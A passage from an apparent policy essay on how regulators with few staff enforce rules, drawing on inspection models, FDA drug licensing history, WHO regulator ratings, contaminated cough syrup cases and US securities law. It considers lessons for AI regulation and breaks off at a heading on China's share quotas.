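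Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students, each playing a firm. In one version, compliance cost 200 per round. Trusted firms had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 if caught violating. Firms on the watch list had a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300. The expected fine on the watch list was therefore 150, less than the cost of complying. But a firm that passed an inspection there had a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group, where it could violate cheaply again.

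Suppose a firm on the watch list counts each future round as worth 10% less than the one before it. It can expect to pay 1,500 in all if it always violates, but only about 877 if it complies on the watch list and violates whenever it is trusted. So it complies while on the watch list, although no single fine would have persuaded it to. In the long run, about 31% of such firms will be on the watch list and complying, and officials will inspect about 29% of all firms each round. If officials instead inspected half of all firms every round and always charged the larger fine, no firm would comply, because the expected fine of 150 would still be less than the 200 it costs to comply.

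The scheme requires officials to readily take firms off the watch list when they pass an inspection. If passing gave only a 10% chance of removal, complying while on the list would cost a firm about 1,737 in the long run, and the firm would be better off always violating.

The students behaved roughly as the model predicts, but compliance differed less between the two groups. They complied 63% of the time on the watch list, where the model predicts they always would, and 11% of the time in the trusted group, where it predicts they never would.

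Evidence from American air pollution rules suggests that the effect can be large outside the laboratory. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which designates repeat offenders as "high priority violators". They estimated that if the agency stopped treating these plants more harshly, damage from pollution would rise by 164% at the same total level of fines. Keeping pollution the same would require 519% more in fines. These figures come from simulations, since the EPA never dropped the policy. An earlier version by Blundell and colleagues describes the policy's effect on a refinery in Texas. After a closed valve caused a leak in 2011, the refinery became a high priority violator, and regulators doubled its fine for a later release similar to earlier ones. It got off the list in 2013 after investing twice in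 pollution control. In their appendix, Blundell and colleagues explain that escalation is better than a flat fine because a flat fine punishes a plant for its first violation before it has had a chance to fix the problem, which takes regulatory effort without changing what the plant does.

A small AI office could do something similar, because it deals with the same few developers at every release. But it would need reliable compliance records. Heyes notes that regulators usually classify a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979 Congress's audit office estimated that only 3% of the American air pollution sources listed as fully compliant really were. The scheme also works by letting trusted firms break the rules, which may be tolerable for a small leak but not for a safety test meant to prevent a catastrophe.

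Harrington's scheme also works poorly alongside private enforcement, at least when private parties can sue as well as report violations. Regulators using it leave many known violations unpunished to give firms a reason to get off the watch list. If environmental groups sue those firms, getting off the list is worth less, and Heyes expects compliance to fall. The same problem would affect the bargains in Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999), in which an agency tolerates violations of one rule in exchange for compliance with another. Suppose that each of two rules costs a firm 15 to obey and the largest possible fine for breaking either is 10. A regulator that punishes every violation gets no compliance. If it instead ignores violations of one rule in return for compliance with the other, the firm will obey that one rule, because doing so costs 15 rather than 20 in fines. So a state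 that wants citizens to detect violations may do better to let them report but keep the decision to prosecute for itself.

### Concentrating on one target at a time

In a 2009 Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, crime policy scholar Mark Kleiman argued for concentrating enforcement. His example has two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break it.

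The authorities can fix this without extra capacity by announcing that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al now faces a certain $15 penalty, so he obeys. Bob then knows he would be the only violator, so he obeys too, and nobody has to be punished. Kleiman points out that this works in theory for any number of people. If ten people break the rule and the authorities pick one at random, each faces an expected penalty of only $1.50. If the authorities instead publish an order of priority, the highest-ranked violator faces the full $15, so nobody wants to be in that position.

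Kleiman proposes concentrating on a few offenders until they behave, then using the freed capacity to add more. Similarly, a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect, because once most people obey, the authorities can easily deal with the few who don't. Kleiman's approach works only if potential offenders are "sufficiently deterrable", according to the abstract of his paper with Beau Kilmer, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). If the penalty were $8 rather than $15, Al would break the rule even if he were certain to be punished. So Kleiman's method is most useful when penalties are large but officials are few, while Harrington's helps when penalties are too small.

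Kleiman's example also assumes that the authorities see every violation and lack only the capacity to punish, but AI offices are more likely to lack the capacity to detect violations. An office that spends all its time checking whether Al obeyed will not notice what Bob is doing, and Bob may know it. Concentrating enforcement should therefore work best for rules whose violation is easy to see, such as a duty to publish a safety policy or register a model. For other rules, it works only if inspections leave something permanent behind, such as equipment that keeps monitoring a firm after the inspectors move on.

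Even so, a small office has another reason to inspect few firms thoroughly rather than many quickly. Firms can spend money to make themselves hard to inspect, for instance by running clean areas of a plant mainly to show visitors. In a model by Heyes, more frequent inspections encourage this spending, while more thorough ones make it less worthwhile.

### Technology, results or management

A regulator must also decide what a rule should regulate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules on technology, which tell firms what equipment or methods to use, from rules on results, which limit the harm but let firms choose the method. They focus mainly on rules on management, which require firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them.

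A rule on results is practical when a regulator can measure the results, or something closely tied to them, at a reasonable cost. Such a rule lets each firm find its own cheapest solution. When firms are alike and their technology is stable, officials can find one good method and require everyone to use it. When officials can't measure results and the firms differ too much for a single method, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for rules on management.

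American meat plants were in that position. Government inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely detects microbes, and the industry was adopting new production processes. Since 1996, plants have had to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the critical points, monitor them and keep records. They don't need advance approval for their plans, but officials can examine the plans and records and take their own samples. In 1992, eight years after an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, the United States adopted a similar rule for dangerous chemicals, covering businesses as different as drug makers and wastewater plants.

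Much of AI seems hard to regulate through rules on either technology or results. Developers differ and change their methods quickly, which is a problem for rules on technology. Results can be hard to measure, especially when errors are rare. *The Verification Tax* (2026) calculates that checking a medical imaging system for reliability across demographic groups, under settings meant to illustrate the EU's AI Act, could take 1.25 million labelled examples, but only about 700,000 exist. Firms may also game the measure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows that providers can get around some requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group, by randomizing between models. It suggests substitute measures that a regulator could enforce, but warns that a badly chosen one could lend "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". These problems are much smaller for common,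 visible errors, so a rule on results could still work for a speech recognition system, for example.

The rules that best fit AI on this test are among the hardest to enforce, which is a problem for a regulator with limited capacity. Officials need judgement to tell a good plan from a bad one, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is ambiguous. Officials can easily check whether a plan exists, covers the required topics and came out on time, but a firm can meet all three requirements with a plan it has no intention of following.

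Whether it is enough to require a plan depends on the firm's incentives. Suppose a study of its operations would cost a company $150,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so the company won't do the study unless the law requires it. But if the study finds the change, the company will make it without further pressure. Massachusetts took this approach with a law that requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. A duty to plan might work similarly for AI failures that embarrass a company or drive away customers. It would do less about a risk that falls mainly on outsiders and that the company could reduce only by delaying a profitable release. For such a risk, officials would also have to check that the company follows its plan, which would largely eliminate the savings in staff.

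### The case for taxes

Many economists would still start with taxes. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that a firm knows what it would cost to reduce the harm it does, while the state usually does not. A tax equal to the harm lets the firm use that knowledge to choose the right level, whereas a state that sets a limit has to guess. If each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, the state can set tax rates that rise with the amount emitted, as it does with income tax.

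They also argue that the state should tax the expected harm when nobody knows how large the harm will be, and they reject the common idea that a limit is better in that case. If the harm in the earlier example were equally likely to be 60 or 140, a tax of 100 would still keep the low-gain firms out and let the high-gain firms continue, with the same average gain of 15. A limit is equivalent to a tax with a rate of zero up to some point and an impossibly high rate beyond it, and there is no reason to think that this is the best tax schedule.

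These arguments concern taxes that the state can collect. Kaplow and Shavell say in their conclusion that they did not consider administrative costs, which are the subject of Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The two pairs agree when A is 50, but only Glaeser and Shleifer have an answer when A is 15.

Kaplow and Shavell's point about learning is harder to dismiss, particularly for a state that wants to start with crude rules and improve them later. A state that taxes pollution can see how much firms cut back at each rate and so learn what cutting back costs them, but one that sets a limit learns very little, because firms just stay within it. Even after ten years, the regulator may know hardly more about where a flat limit should be. A state that starts with limits therefore needs some other source of information, such as registration or incident reports. Better measurement can also make price-based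 rules practical earlier, as in the Indian city of Surat, where factories trade pollution permits under automatic monitoring.

### Getting around a simple limit

Firms can often technically comply with a crude limit while carrying on as before. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western institutions. These swaps, which are agreements to exchange payments, gave the banks much the same exposure as a loan without counting as one. Glaeser and Shleifer recognise the problem but don't see it as a reason to prefer taxes, since a state that can't spot a disguised loan is unlikely to manage a complicated tax on foreign debt.

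That is a fair reply if the only alternative is a tax, but it doesn't make the limit effective. A government in Mexico's position could limit swaps too, but banks could then find another contract to use, and each new limit would make the rule less simple. It could instead let officials judge transactions by their purpose rather than their form, but that would bring back the judgement the bright line was supposed to remove. Limits should work best where evasion is expensive or there are few evaders. Banks were unusually well placed to find a substitute because moving money is their business.

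### Harms too large for a fine

All these models rely on some penalty to deter firms. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the standard formula, in which the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a violation does €1 billion of harm and officials would catch it one time in four, the fine should be €4 billion. But the European Commission could fine an AI developer with €10 billion in turnover at most €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models. Regulators with the least capacity are the least likely to detect violations, so they need the largest fines.

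Raising the legal maximum fine would help only up to a point, because no firm can pay more than it owns. Heyes cites American evidence that large companies put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that a fine or lawsuit can't reach the rest of the group. Even an affordable fine may not affect the people who made the decision. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that how companies pay their managers often undermines penalties aimed at the company or the managers. It also finds that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. This is a particular problem for small regulators, because self-reporting saves them the work of detection.

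Lawsuits after an accident have a similar weakness, although they cost the state little. Shavell (2012) compares regulation with liability for negligence, under which courts examine a firm's conduct only if it has caused harm. Most firms never cause a serious accident, so nobody has to examine most of them. But because courts act only after harm, liability is unsuitable as the main protection against an engineered pandemic, which would probably leave victims with claims far larger than the developer's assets.

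A limit on conduct suits such risks better because officials can punish the breach before anyone is hurt. They still have to detect the breach, though, and if the harm would be irreversible, they have to detect it in time to stop it.

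## Did drug regulators license products before they had the staff to judge them?

A state can keep harmful products off the market by requiring sellers to get permission. Nearly every country now does this for medicines. The United States took more than half a century to adopt the requirement in full, and Congress generally gave the drug regulator new duties before it had the staff to carry them out. In the meantime, the agency relied on deadlines, outside experts and help from doctors.

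### Policing labels after sale

Congress passed the first national drug law in 1906. It banned false labels and adulterated products in trade between states, but a company could still sell a new drug without testing it or notifying the government. Officials had to find a bad product on the market and prove in court that it broke the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered false claims about a drug's ingredients but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims about cures the next year, but officials had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, so sellers who believed their worthless remedies worked did not break the law.

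*Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, lists what the agency wanted from a new law in the 1930s, including control over advertising and a clear right to inspect factories. The first bill reached the Senate in 1933 and was stuck in Congress for five years.

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's timeline. Selling an untested poison was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. The agency recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but the search for this one product took nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists.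 Massengill paid a fine of $26,100.

### Sixty days to object

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Officials could extend the period to 180 days and could refuse a drug if the evidence was inadequate. The law exempted drugs already on the market, which spared the agency a large backlog at the start.

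Even so, the FDA received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, according to *Part III* of the agency's history. That is an average of more than two every working day. In 1960 the agency had only seven full-time and four part-time physicians to review them. If applications were still arriving at the average rate since 1947, each full-time doctor would have had about one new drug to judge every week. Chemists and pharmacologists shared the work, but that still left doctors little time to decide whether a drug was safe.

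Default approval made this workload possible. Reviewers could concentrate on the applications that worried them and let the rest take effect.

The agency also got help from doctors. Within two months of the act, it began to identify drugs, including sulfanilamide's relatives, that no label could make safe for patients to use on their own. Patients needed a prescription for these, so a physician had to judge each case, at no cost to the FDA. Congress settled the boundary between prescription and nonprescription drugs in 1951. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the agency spent more effort on illegal sales of amphetamines and barbiturates than on all its other drug problems combined, and some inspectors went undercover as truck drivers.

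Default approval nearly led to disaster in 1960, when the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a physician who had joined the FDA a month earlier, thought the safety evidence was too weak and objected before the 60 days allowed for review ran out. Whenever the company sent more data, a new 60-day period began, and she objected again. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to thousands of babies born with severe deformities. If Kelsey had fallen behind and missed the first deadline, American pharmacies could lawfully have stocked it before the end of 1960.

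Some Americans took thalidomide anyway. The law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing with little supervision, and Richardson-Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors. Some 20,000 patients received them, and at least 17 American children were born with deformities.

### Proof before sale

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended default approval, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. The agency gained more control over trials and better access to factory records. It also had to check whether all the drugs introduced since 1938 worked.

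Officials did not have to run the experiments themselves. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which considers similar proposals for frontier AI models, Carpenter and Ezell call this system "approval regulation", which combines compulsory testing by the company with a regulator's veto. They point out that most of its cost lies in the company's tests rather than the agency's decision. The veto also gives a regulator leverage over a firm even when fines are small, because companies earn most from their newest drugs and want to keep a good reputation with the officials who will judge the next one.

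But Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval depends on conditions that regulators did not create alone. Officials must be able to identify each product and its maker, know which harms to look for, and see when tests are taking place. There must also be few enough companies for them to follow. In the United States, hospitals, doctors and insurers all make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely. Where people buy most of their medicines from informal sellers, a regulator's veto has much less effect.

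The agency didn't have enough specialists to judge 24 years of old drugs, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. The academy set up about 30 panels of outside experts. Within about three years, the panels assessed more than 3,000 products and some 16,000 claims about what those products could treat.

Acting on the outside panels' findings took far longer, because only the FDA could order a drug off the market and companies could contest its decisions. In 1972 a federal court ruled that the agency was moving too slowly and set a timetable. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Some of the ineffective drugs had stayed on sale for many years after Congress demanded proof that drugs worked. The panels made up for the FDA's lack of experts, but it still lacked the lawyers and officials to carry cases through.

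For drugs sold without a prescription, the FDA saved effort by judging ingredients instead of products. There were about 300,000 such products but only several hundred active ingredients, so from 1972 expert panels wrote rules for each class of drug. A company that followed the rules needed no individual approval. But products could usually stay on sale during the review, which removed any pressure to finish it. The FDA proposed rules covering triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in soap, in 1978. It barred triclosan from consumer hand soaps in 2016, after an environmental group had sued to force a decision.

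### Paying for reviewers

New drugs had the opposite problem, since delay kept them off the market. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application, but by the late 1980s approval typically took more than two years. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees, which it could spend only on reviewing drugs, and the FDA committed to deadlines in return. It used the money to hire about 600 more staff.

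Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Approval times were already falling before the FDA began charging drug companies fees, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. But the economist Ernst Berndt and his co-authors found that approvals sped up by more than the earlier trend would predict. Carpenter and three co-authors found in 2003 that approval speed depended on how many reviewers the FDA had, not on whether fees or taxes paid for them. A government that can afford to pay reviewers from taxes could therefore approve drugs just as fast without charging the industry.

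Speed could also have made decisions worse. The audit office found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of 3.5% of drugs approved from 1993 to 2000 and 3.1% of those approved in the previous eight years. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be chance. But in 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA economists disputed the data, and the riskiest applications may simply take longest to judge. Under the fee system, a missed deadline does not put a drug on sale, as it did under the 1938 law, so reviewers can still reject a drug when they are rushed.

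Fees also affect who has influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. It also argues that the FDA is much weaker after a drug goes on sale than before. The fee law initially widened that gap, because the fees could fund reviews but not the monitoring of drugs already on the market.

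### The argument over delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs each year had dropped from around 40 before the law to 16 after it, and his model, based on earlier trends, predicted that it would have stayed about the same without the law. He saw little sign that the law had kept worthless drugs away from patients, since doctors had already been quick to abandon them. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equal to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases. The same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs reached British patients years earlier, a delay people began to call the "drug lag".

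Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that other causes explain much of the decline and that American rules made it about twice as large. The effect of regulation could be larger still, since Britain had also tightened its rules, though less.

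Early access sometimes harmed patients. Critics of the FDA often mentioned practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States. British doctors later found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Later history suggests that understaffing was a large part of the problem. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA typically finished its first review in 303 days, compared with 366 for the European Union's regulator and 352 for Canada's. Most drugs approved in more than one of these places reached the United States first. Companies still had to prove that a drug worked, though the FDA had also become more flexible about the evidence for serious diseases. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews under the fee system saved at least 140,000 years of life,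 and that drugs later withdrawn for safety caused the loss of at most 56,000. If that is even roughly right, a licensing law without enough reviewers was causing many deaths every year, though these attract less attention than deaths from a poisoning because nobody can identify the patients who died waiting.

### How many countries can judge a drug

Most countries adopted drug licensing without the staff to review the products. The World Health Organization (WHO) measures this gap by grading national medicines regulators from 1 to 4. Its assessors look at tasks such as registering products, inspecting factories, testing samples and tracking side effects. The table gives the grades and two counts, one for the world and one for the 47 countries in WHO's African Region, which excludes Egypt and several other North African states.

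| Level | What it means | World, April 2022 | African Region, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 98 | 37 |
| 2 | The regulator partly performs the essential tasks | 40 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | The system is stable and works well (3), or is advanced and still improving (4) | 56 | 7 |
| No data | | 0 | 2 |

By December 2025, the number of countries at the top two levels, or with an equivalent WHO listing, had risen to 62, according to WHO's annual report, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The other 132 of WHO's 194 members were below level 3. Ethiopia moved up during 2025, and Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026 (WHO, 2026). Mozambique followed in August, becoming the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. At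 the earlier pace of about six countries in three and a half years, the rest would need more than 70 years to catch up.

The African figures also show that regulators tend to take on approvals before market checks. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy on regulation* (2025) counts 46 countries that can assess the quality of medical products before approving them, but only 25 that regularly check products on the market. In surveys in 2019 and 2020, WHO's laboratories fully tested 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria drugs and found problems with 190 of them, or 43%. Those samples may not be typical, but they suggest that approval is weak evidence of the quality of the medicine a patient gets.

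### Borrowing another regulator's work

Reliance lets a small regulator approve a medicine without repeating the scientific review. In its prequalification programme, WHO reviews each product's data, inspects the factory and lists the products that pass. If the manufacturer agrees, WHO sends its full reports to a national regulator, which can concentrate on local questions and make its own decision. A similar route uses reports from strong national regulators.

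In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days through reliance, which means using a scientific review that has already been done. Zimbabwe took 18. WHO recorded 198 approvals through reliance in 2025, counting each product once for every country that approved it, and 1,712 since the scheme began in 2013. Regulators met their 90-day target for only 53% of the prequalified products they approved this way, down from 69% a year earlier. Since the science had already been reviewed, the delays must have had another cause, such as paperwork or a shortage of staff.

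Neighbouring countries can also review a drug together, each supplying a few experts, and then register it separately. Southern African regulators have recommended 211 products this way since 2013, and East African regulators have recommended 158 since 2015. These joint reviews depend on donors, which WHO says makes them irregular. WHO's own department lost 35 experienced people in 2025 when governments cut their aid. A country that relies on others to review drugs saves money, but it can lose those reviewers when a budget is cut elsewhere.

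Reliance also works only for products that a competent regulator has examined. Prequalification began with vaccines and now covers medicines for diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. Ordinary cough syrup is not among the priorities, and WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) notes that not every product is eligible.

### Licensed factories, poisoned syrup

In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died of kidney failure after taking syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company. WHO tested the syrups and found diethylene glycol, the solvent that had killed Massengill's customers in 1937, and a related poison. Manufacturers dissolve cough medicine in harmless liquids such as propylene glycol, but a cheaper industrial chemical can replace them by mistake or through fraud. The Gambia had no laboratory able to detect the contamination. A government inquiry found that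 the importer had never registered the syrups, so the country had not applied its licence requirement to them.

India leaves manufacturing licences largely to its state governments, and Maiden had one. Inspectors who visited after the deaths found that the company had not tested its propylene glycol for the two poisons. The Indian government nevertheless reported that its own samples of the syrups were clean, contradicting WHO's results.

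In the next case, Uzbekistan required tests on imported medicines that could have stopped a syrup from another Indian company, Marion Biotech, but prosecutors said that a distributor paid officials $33,000 to skip them. In 2024 a court convicted 23 people over the deaths of 68 children who had taken the syrup.

In 2025 more than 20 children died in India, most of them in Madhya Pradesh, after taking a syrup called Coldrif. It contained over 48% diethylene glycol, when the limit is 0.1%. The state of Tamil Nadu had licensed the manufacturer, Sresan, in 2011 and renewed the licence in 2016. Inspectors who visited the factory after the deaths recorded more than 350 violations. Many must have been there for years, so a routine visit would probably have found them. Officials at the central regulator said that Sresan was not in their database.

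India had drug regulators, and WHO had rated its vaccine regulation at level 3 only a year before the Coldrif deaths. But these ratings often apply only to particular products. WHO lists Viet Nam at level 3 for vaccines alone, for example. A strong rating may not prevent such failures either. More than 200 Indonesian children died in 2022 from syrups made with contaminated ingredients, and three years later WHO recognized Indonesia's regulator as one that others can rely on.

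Inspecting a factory before licensing it would not be enough, because a company can poison a batch years later by changing its supplier. India's central and state regulators began targeting risky factories in December 2022 and had inspected about 900 by 2025. India has more than 10,000 drug factories, so even this campaign left most of them uninspected.

### What decided the order

Congress acted when it did because of crises. It passed the 1938 law within a year of the Elixir deaths, after five years of delay, and the 1962 law within months of the news about thalidomide.

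Politics had more influence on what the laws required. The Elixir deaths led directly to the safety review, which earlier versions of the bill had lacked. But thalidomide was also a safety disaster, and Congress responded by requiring proof that drugs work, a test thalidomide would have passed because it was an effective sedative. The requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. Congress dropped his proposals on patents and prices but kept the efficacy requirement.

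A shortage of staff does not seem to have stopped Congress from giving the FDA new duties, but it did affect how the agency carried them out, leading to default approvals, borrowed experts and long delays. Science was a firmer limit than staffing, because doctors did not have modern randomized trials until the 1940s. In 1906, even a large agency could not have judged reliably whether most drugs worked.

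No country tried different orders of hiring reviewers and requiring licenses side by side, so nobody knows whether the United States would have done better by hiring reviewers before 1962 or by keeping default approval for low-risk drugs. Britain, the obvious comparison, set up an expert committee after thalidomide to review new drugs by voluntary agreement with the industry, and made licensing compulsory only in 1971. British patients got some drugs sooner than Americans did, but Britain's national health service also bought most of the country's medicines, which gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. Poorer countries mostly adopted licensing before they could check their markets, the reverse of the American order, but their regulators also had less money and weaker courts, so their failures can't be blamed on the order alone.

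India unintentionally came closest to a direct comparison. Since June 2023 it has required a certificate from an approved laboratory for exported cough syrup, but it did not require one for syrup sold in India. The children who died in 2025 had taken syrup from the domestic market, and Indian officials told WHO that none of it had been exported. One cluster of deaths is weak evidence, and exporters may have better factories. But a laboratory can screen for diethylene glycol cheaply against a fixed limit, without judging whether the syrup relieves a cough.

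## What did financial regulators put first?

American law on selling shares and bonds developed in the opposite direction from drug law, which started with rules against false labels and reached full licensing after half a century. From 1911, many states required sellers to get an official's permission first. In 1933, Congress chose disclosure rules for the whole country, leaving investors to judge what they were buying.

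### Permission in Kansas

Joseph Dolley, the Kansas bank commissioner, tried disclosure before he had any power to require it. In April 1910 he announced in the newspapers that his office would answer questions about any company selling stock in the state. He wrote to the companies for their accounts and warned that he would advise people not to buy from any that didn't send satisfactory ones. Some never replied, and others left out whatever they didn't want him to see, according to a 1911 magazine report reprinted in *A Century of Investor Protection* (2011), a history by NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators.

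In March 1911 Kansas passed the first "blue sky law", as state laws against worthless securities came to be called. A company had to file its accounts, contracts and business plan, and could sell its securities only if the commissioner judged that they promised "a fair return". Lawyers call this merit review, because the official judges the investment itself as well as what the seller says about it.

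Dolley already had 862 state banks to supervise, so he got others to do much of the work. Companies paid for their own inspections. He asked the banks to telegraph him if they heard of anyone selling stock without a licence. The banks usually heard, because customers withdrew their savings to buy the stock, and the banks were glad to see the sellers go. *Blue Sky, or Buyer Beware* (Ress, 2023) recounts that when a promoter claimed to have invented a revolutionary battery, Dolley asked university engineers, who called it a fake within a month.

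The banks' help may have come with influence over the laws. Mahoney (2003) found in *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* that the kind of law a state adopted depended heavily on how many small banks in the state competed with securities salesmen for people's savings.

Nobody knows exactly how many companies Kansas turned away. The 1911 report gives 44 approvals out of about 550 applications in the first six months. *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation* (Mahoney and Mei, 2025) cites a 1916 study that counted only 111 applications and 49 approvals in the first two years. Ress notes that the 1916 study's author sided with the securities firms, while Dolley often exaggerated his successes. Officials refused most applications by either count.

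Some sellers didn't apply for permits. Don Moun Day, a promoter in the state capital, sold Kansans contracts for five-acre plots in a New Mexico irrigation scheme without one. The state investigated in 1913, after the commissioner's office received letters about the scheme. An official travelled to New Mexico and found that Moun Day's option to buy the land had expired and somebody else held the water rights. A federal court later convicted him of mail fraud, largely on the state's evidence. By the time the case stopped the sales, Moun Day had been selling without a permit for about two years, and he and his wife had made as much as $500,000. Ress nevertheless treats the case as a success for the law.

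States found it harder to regulate sellers outside their borders. Most lawyers held that a sale took place where the seller accepted the order. A New York broker could therefore write to a farmer in Kansas, receive his order by post and complete the sale under New York law, which did not require permission for each offering. By 1931 every state except Nevada had a blue sky law. Even so, *Securities as Subjects of Interstate Commerce*, a law review note of the period, cited estimates that Americans had lost $25 billion to securities swindles in a decade, and blamed sales by mail. Securities firms also challenged the laws in court, and federal judges struck down several before the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1917.

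### Did merit review help?

Two studies of the blue sky laws reach opposite conclusions, probably because they cover different companies. *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance* (Agrawal 2013) compared mining companies in states with and without such a law. After a law passed, mining companies paid 6 to 13% more in dividends and increased the value of their shares outstanding by 10 to 14%. Maine's law punished fraud but required no permission, and its companies did about as well as the others. This suggests that the threat of being sued or prosecuted helped investors more than the official's review did, though one state is a small sample.

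Mahoney and Mei studied all of manufacturing, including small firms that had never sold shares. They found that capital grew more slowly in states with blue sky laws and that about 2.6 more businesses per 1,000 failed each year, compared with a failure rate of about 9 per 1,000 before the laws. In Kansas, manufacturing capital per person in 1914 was 16% lower than in a weighted average of similar states without such a law. They think officials refused too many sound but unknown companies because they would be blamed if investors lost money, but not if a refusal kept a factory from being built. Drug reviewers are likewise blamed more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one.

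Ress replies that manufacturing capital in Kansas grew by 129% between 1909 and 1919, faster than in New York. But New York was already a rich industrial state, so the comparison doesn't show how fast Kansas would have grown without the law. Mahoney and Mei's method is better, although they also had to adjust because the states that adopted these laws early had already been growing more slowly.

### Disclosure in Washington

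The men who drafted the Securities Act of 1933 deliberately rejected merit review. A company selling securities to the public had to file a registration statement with the government and give buyers the main facts. Officials could stop a sale if the statement was false or incomplete, but not because the investment was bad. The statement took effect after 20 days unless they intervened, and an amendment restarted the 20-day wait. The drug law that Congress passed five years later had similar timing rules.

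Missing the deadline was less dangerous for securities than for drugs because buyers still had the documents. If these were misleading, buyers could sue the company, its directors, the banks that sold the securities and the accountants who certified the figures. In 1934 Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to run the system and required companies listed on stock exchanges to keep reporting. It did not create a dedicated overseer for the accountants until 2002.

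In practice, the new system may have differed less from merit review than the statute suggests. A company in a hurry to raise money had good reason to accept whatever changes officials asked for, since a dispute could delay the sale. Platt (2024), working from archives and oral histories, argues that historians should look at how officials ran the system. He calls the usual story, in which a few brilliant drafters got the law right, an "origin myth". The Act also exempted private sales to a few investors and sales within a single state, so state officials remained responsible for many of the small local schemes that had worried Dolley.

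Economists have argued about the effects of the Securities Act of 1933 since 1964, when George Stigler compared how buyers of new shares fared before and after it. He concluded that the law had made no important difference, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation. But stock exchanges and some states required much of the same information before 1933, so his test compared one form of compulsory disclosure with another. In *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, Simon (1989) found that after the Act, returns on new issues strayed less from what investors could have expected. This may be because investors were better informed, or because the riskiest companies stopped selling to the public.

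The clearest evidence comes from 1964, when Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, found that the most affected companies' shares beat the market by about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Investors evidently valued the information, but they were also investing in a country with working courts, an established regulator and professional analysts who read company reports.

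### China's share quotas

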